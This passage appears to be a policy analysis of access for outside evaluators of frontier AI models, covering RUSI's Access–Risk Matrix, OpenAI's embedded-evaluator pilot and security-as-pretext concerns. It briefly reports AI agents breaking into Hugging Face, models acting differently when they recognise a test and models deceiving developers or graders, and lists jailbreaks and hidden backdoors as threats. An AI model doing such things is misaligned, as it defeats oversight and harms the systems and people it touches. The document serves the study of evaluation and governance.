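RUSI expects American restrictions to encourage more countries to develop their own models or rely on open weights. The European Commission has announced a technological sovereignty package that includes support for European AI tools and infrastructure. A British coalition that includes BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK plans to design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model".

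The June restrictions can't have caused all of this. Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, in February, and plans as large as the Commission's take months to prepare. Countries also choose Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap and easy to adapt. The directive mainly gave supporters of these projects a good example of what can go wrong when a country depends on another's models.

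A sovereign model also doesn't end dependence on the United States if its developer trains it on American chips. Washington could restrict future chip shipments, although it couldn't switch off a model already running in Britain. RUSI itself doubts that full independence is achievable.

### Why evaluators need more access than customers

Suppose an outside evaluator asks a model for help with a cyberattack and it refuses. With a customer's account, the evaluator can't easily tell whether the model lacks the skill or its safeguards are hiding it. The evaluator could find out by testing a version without the safeguards, but that version would also be one of the most dangerous if it were stolen.

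Testing a finished model has other limits. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 are an example. Risks also depend on company procedures, such as whether monitors cover every place the model runs, which an evaluator can't learn by questioning the model. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

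The EU's code of practice asks developers to give evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources" but does not define "sufficient". A developer can therefore refuse deeper access on security grounds without having to show that a safer arrangement was impossible.

### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

Hurel and colleagues tried to make these decisions less arbitrary by drawing up a matrix of the risks that come with each kind of access. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all, including people from frontier AI companies. Experts reviewed drafts in early 2026. The matrix covers only closed models and non-government evaluators.

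It uses three access levels that other researchers had proposed. At AL1, or black-box access, the evaluator sends questions and sees the answers. At AL2, or grey-box access, the evaluator also gets partial information about the inside of the model, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible words, and may be able to fine-tune it. At AL3, or white-box access, the evaluator has access to the weights, training data and development documents.

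The study rates a threat as high when the access is a primary means of carrying it out, so that the attack would be much harder without it:

| What the evaluator can reach | Levels | Threats rated high |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | AL1–AL2 | Jailbreaks |
| The model's internals, read only | AL2–AL3 | Model theft, accidental exposure |
| The model's internals, with power to change them | AL2–AL3 | Manipulation, jailbreaks, weaponisation, access that outlasts its term |
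| Settings | AL1–AL2 | None |
| Training data | AL2–AL3 | Capability reconstruction, accidental exposure |
| Results of earlier evaluations | AL1–AL2 | Accidental exposure |
| Connected tools | AL1–AL2 | Access that outlasts its term |
| Computing infrastructure | AL2–AL3 | Stolen credentials, access that outlasts its term |

The study then recommends controls for most of the threats:

| Threat | What happens | Main controls |
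|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone copies the weights or distils the model | Work inside a secure environment that blocks exports, logged sessions, staff screening |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the training to build a similar model | Access limited to the task, review of query patterns |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model, for example by adding a hidden backdoor | No separate entry |
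| Jailbreak | Someone gets past the safeguards | Isolated fine-tuning, a limited testing period, agreed rules for disclosing flaws |
| Weaponisation | Someone uses the model to cause real harm | Vetting, prompt reports of dangerous abilities to the developer |
| Accidental exposure | Someone reveals sensitive material by mistake | Secure handling, training, a duty to report incidents |
| Credential compromise | Someone steals the evaluator's login | Hardware keys, minimal permissions, a check of the evaluator's security before access |
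| Access persistence | Access stays open after the work ends | Credentials that expire automatically, checks for unused accounts |

The missing entry is a serious gap, because the study considers the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access, and manipulation is one of its main dangers. Isolated fine-tuning would help, but evaluators and developers would also need to ensure that an altered copy never replaces the original.

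Some of the ratings are debatable. Hurel and colleagues describe them as indicative and base them on expert judgement, published research and public incidents. Few of those incidents involved evaluators. The closest is the 2023 leak of LLaMA, which Meta had shared with approved researchers. The jailbreak rating also needs care because developers often want evaluators to find jailbreaks. Any customer can also look for jailbreaks in a model already on sale, so strict conditions on an AL1 evaluator would protect the evaluator's findings more than the model.

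A larger limitation is that the matrix rates the risks of giving an evaluator access but not the risks of withholding it. It is also a security failure if an evaluator misses a model's habit of deceiving its developer because they couldn't see the training records. Google supported the project, and developers have more to lose from a leak than from an evaluation that finds too little. The study could still help an evaluator challenge a blanket refusal, because it recommends controls for most of the threats in the matrix.

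### OpenAI's embedded evaluators

In September 2026, after Anthropic made a similar pledge, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations for a pilot: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to examine whether models try to undermine human control. The team will look at training, evaluations and internal use (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work (*OpenAI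 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

Transluce has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists the terms of the review in unusual detail. Transluce's staff work at OpenAI's offices on devices the company provides, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI pays for the computing but doesn't pay Transluce or its staff. The staff can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish results about it.

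These arrangements reduce several of the risks in RUSI's matrix. An evaluator who works on OpenAI's machines has less opportunity to remove model weights, and a small non-profit doesn't have to build a secure facility. But they also let OpenAI control what the evaluator can see and, to some extent, publish, because OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's further requests and can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information.

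Critics say this falls well short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objecting that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers also warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

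OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also told NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations. Transluce plans to document its conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which is at least a starting point.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, which OpenAI set up voluntarily, but agrees that it does not meet the September promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The pilot can still produce useful evidence, as long as readers don't treat a report on a few selected systems as a judgement on the whole company.

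### Does tiering lead to fragmentation, exclusion and capture?

RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for access tiers. Its concern is "securitisation", a term from security studies for treating an issue as an existential threat so that a small group can take exceptional measures outside ordinary politics. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers and governments set their own access terms, often without published criteria.
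2. The terms differ, so applicants and evaluators can't be sure what they need (fragmentation).
3. American companies and officials decide, so other countries depend on choices they can't influence (exclusion).
4. Each developer negotiates with Washington alone, so the government can shape access to suit its own interests (capture).
5. Shared standards would reduce these problems.

The best defence of fragmented rules is that a model able to break into well-defended systems should have stricter conditions than one that mostly explains malware. The providers' security rules also differ less than their programmes' names suggest, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all use phishing-resistant logins. Most of the duplication is in the applications. If the three companies accepted the same proof of security, a small testing firm could pay for one assessment instead of three.

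A security condition is partly meant to exclude applicants who would misuse the model or protect it badly, but that doesn't justify excluding a whole country. Published criteria would let a well-protected hospital in Lyon qualify on the same terms as one in Boston. Publishing them would also preserve most of the security benefit, because an attacker who knows that a provider requires hardware keys still has to obtain one.

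RUSI's point about capture is harder to answer. A developer that gives the US government early access can gain contracts and an advantage over its competitors, so even a voluntary arrangement is difficult to refuse, especially for a company already in a dispute with the Pentagon. RUSI thinks a common standard would help developers resist such pressure together.

A shared standard might help, but it would not override export law. Commerce could have issued the June directive whatever standard the industry had adopted. Companies can also shape a standard to suit their own interests. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for its outside assessors, including time to fix problems before publication. That delay can be sensible for a dangerous flaw, but the company being assessed should not write the rules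 alone. Evaluators, small organisations and foreign governments would need to help write a shared standard.

### When security is a pretext

Security is a good reason to refuse access when the applicant would create a serious risk that no practical control can reduce enough, and a pretext when the provider or government really wants to protect its reputation, sales or political position. Outsiders can't see motives, but they can look at how a refusal works in practice.

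A provider that cares about security should be willing to consider safer forms of access. OpenAI has reason to restrict access to its Slack messages after the reported 2023 break-in to its internal messaging system. But it could let an evaluator search selected channels on a company device and log every search. If OpenAI also rejected that without explaining the remaining risk, its security explanation would be less convincing.

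Some of the pilot's terms have a clearer security rationale than others. Screening staff and keeping them on company devices directly reduce the risk of theft. The ban on publishing results about internal models may protect trade secrets, but a finding that such a model deceives its graders would be of little use to a thief. OpenAI has accepted some checks on its discretion. Transluce's full, unredacted findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can't demand redactions from Apollo merely because a finding is unfavourable.

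The June directive at first seemed to single out Anthropic, but two weeks later the US government also limited OpenAI's GPT-5.6. This suggests that officials were concerned about cyber capabilities more broadly, even if the dispute with Anthropic affected how they acted.

A provider that refuses access to a small testing firm may profit by selling the firm's clients a managed service. This financial motive doesn't prove that the refusal is a pretext, because the managed service may also be safer. It would be much stronger evidence of a pretext if the provider accepted a large firm with the same controls, or kept refusing the small firm after it fixed every weakness the provider had named.

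Written reasons would make these comparisons possible. Providers could also publish how many applicants they refused, broken down by country, size and reason, and how many succeeded after improving their security. Transluce has promised similar reporting for its own pilot, covering what access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions.
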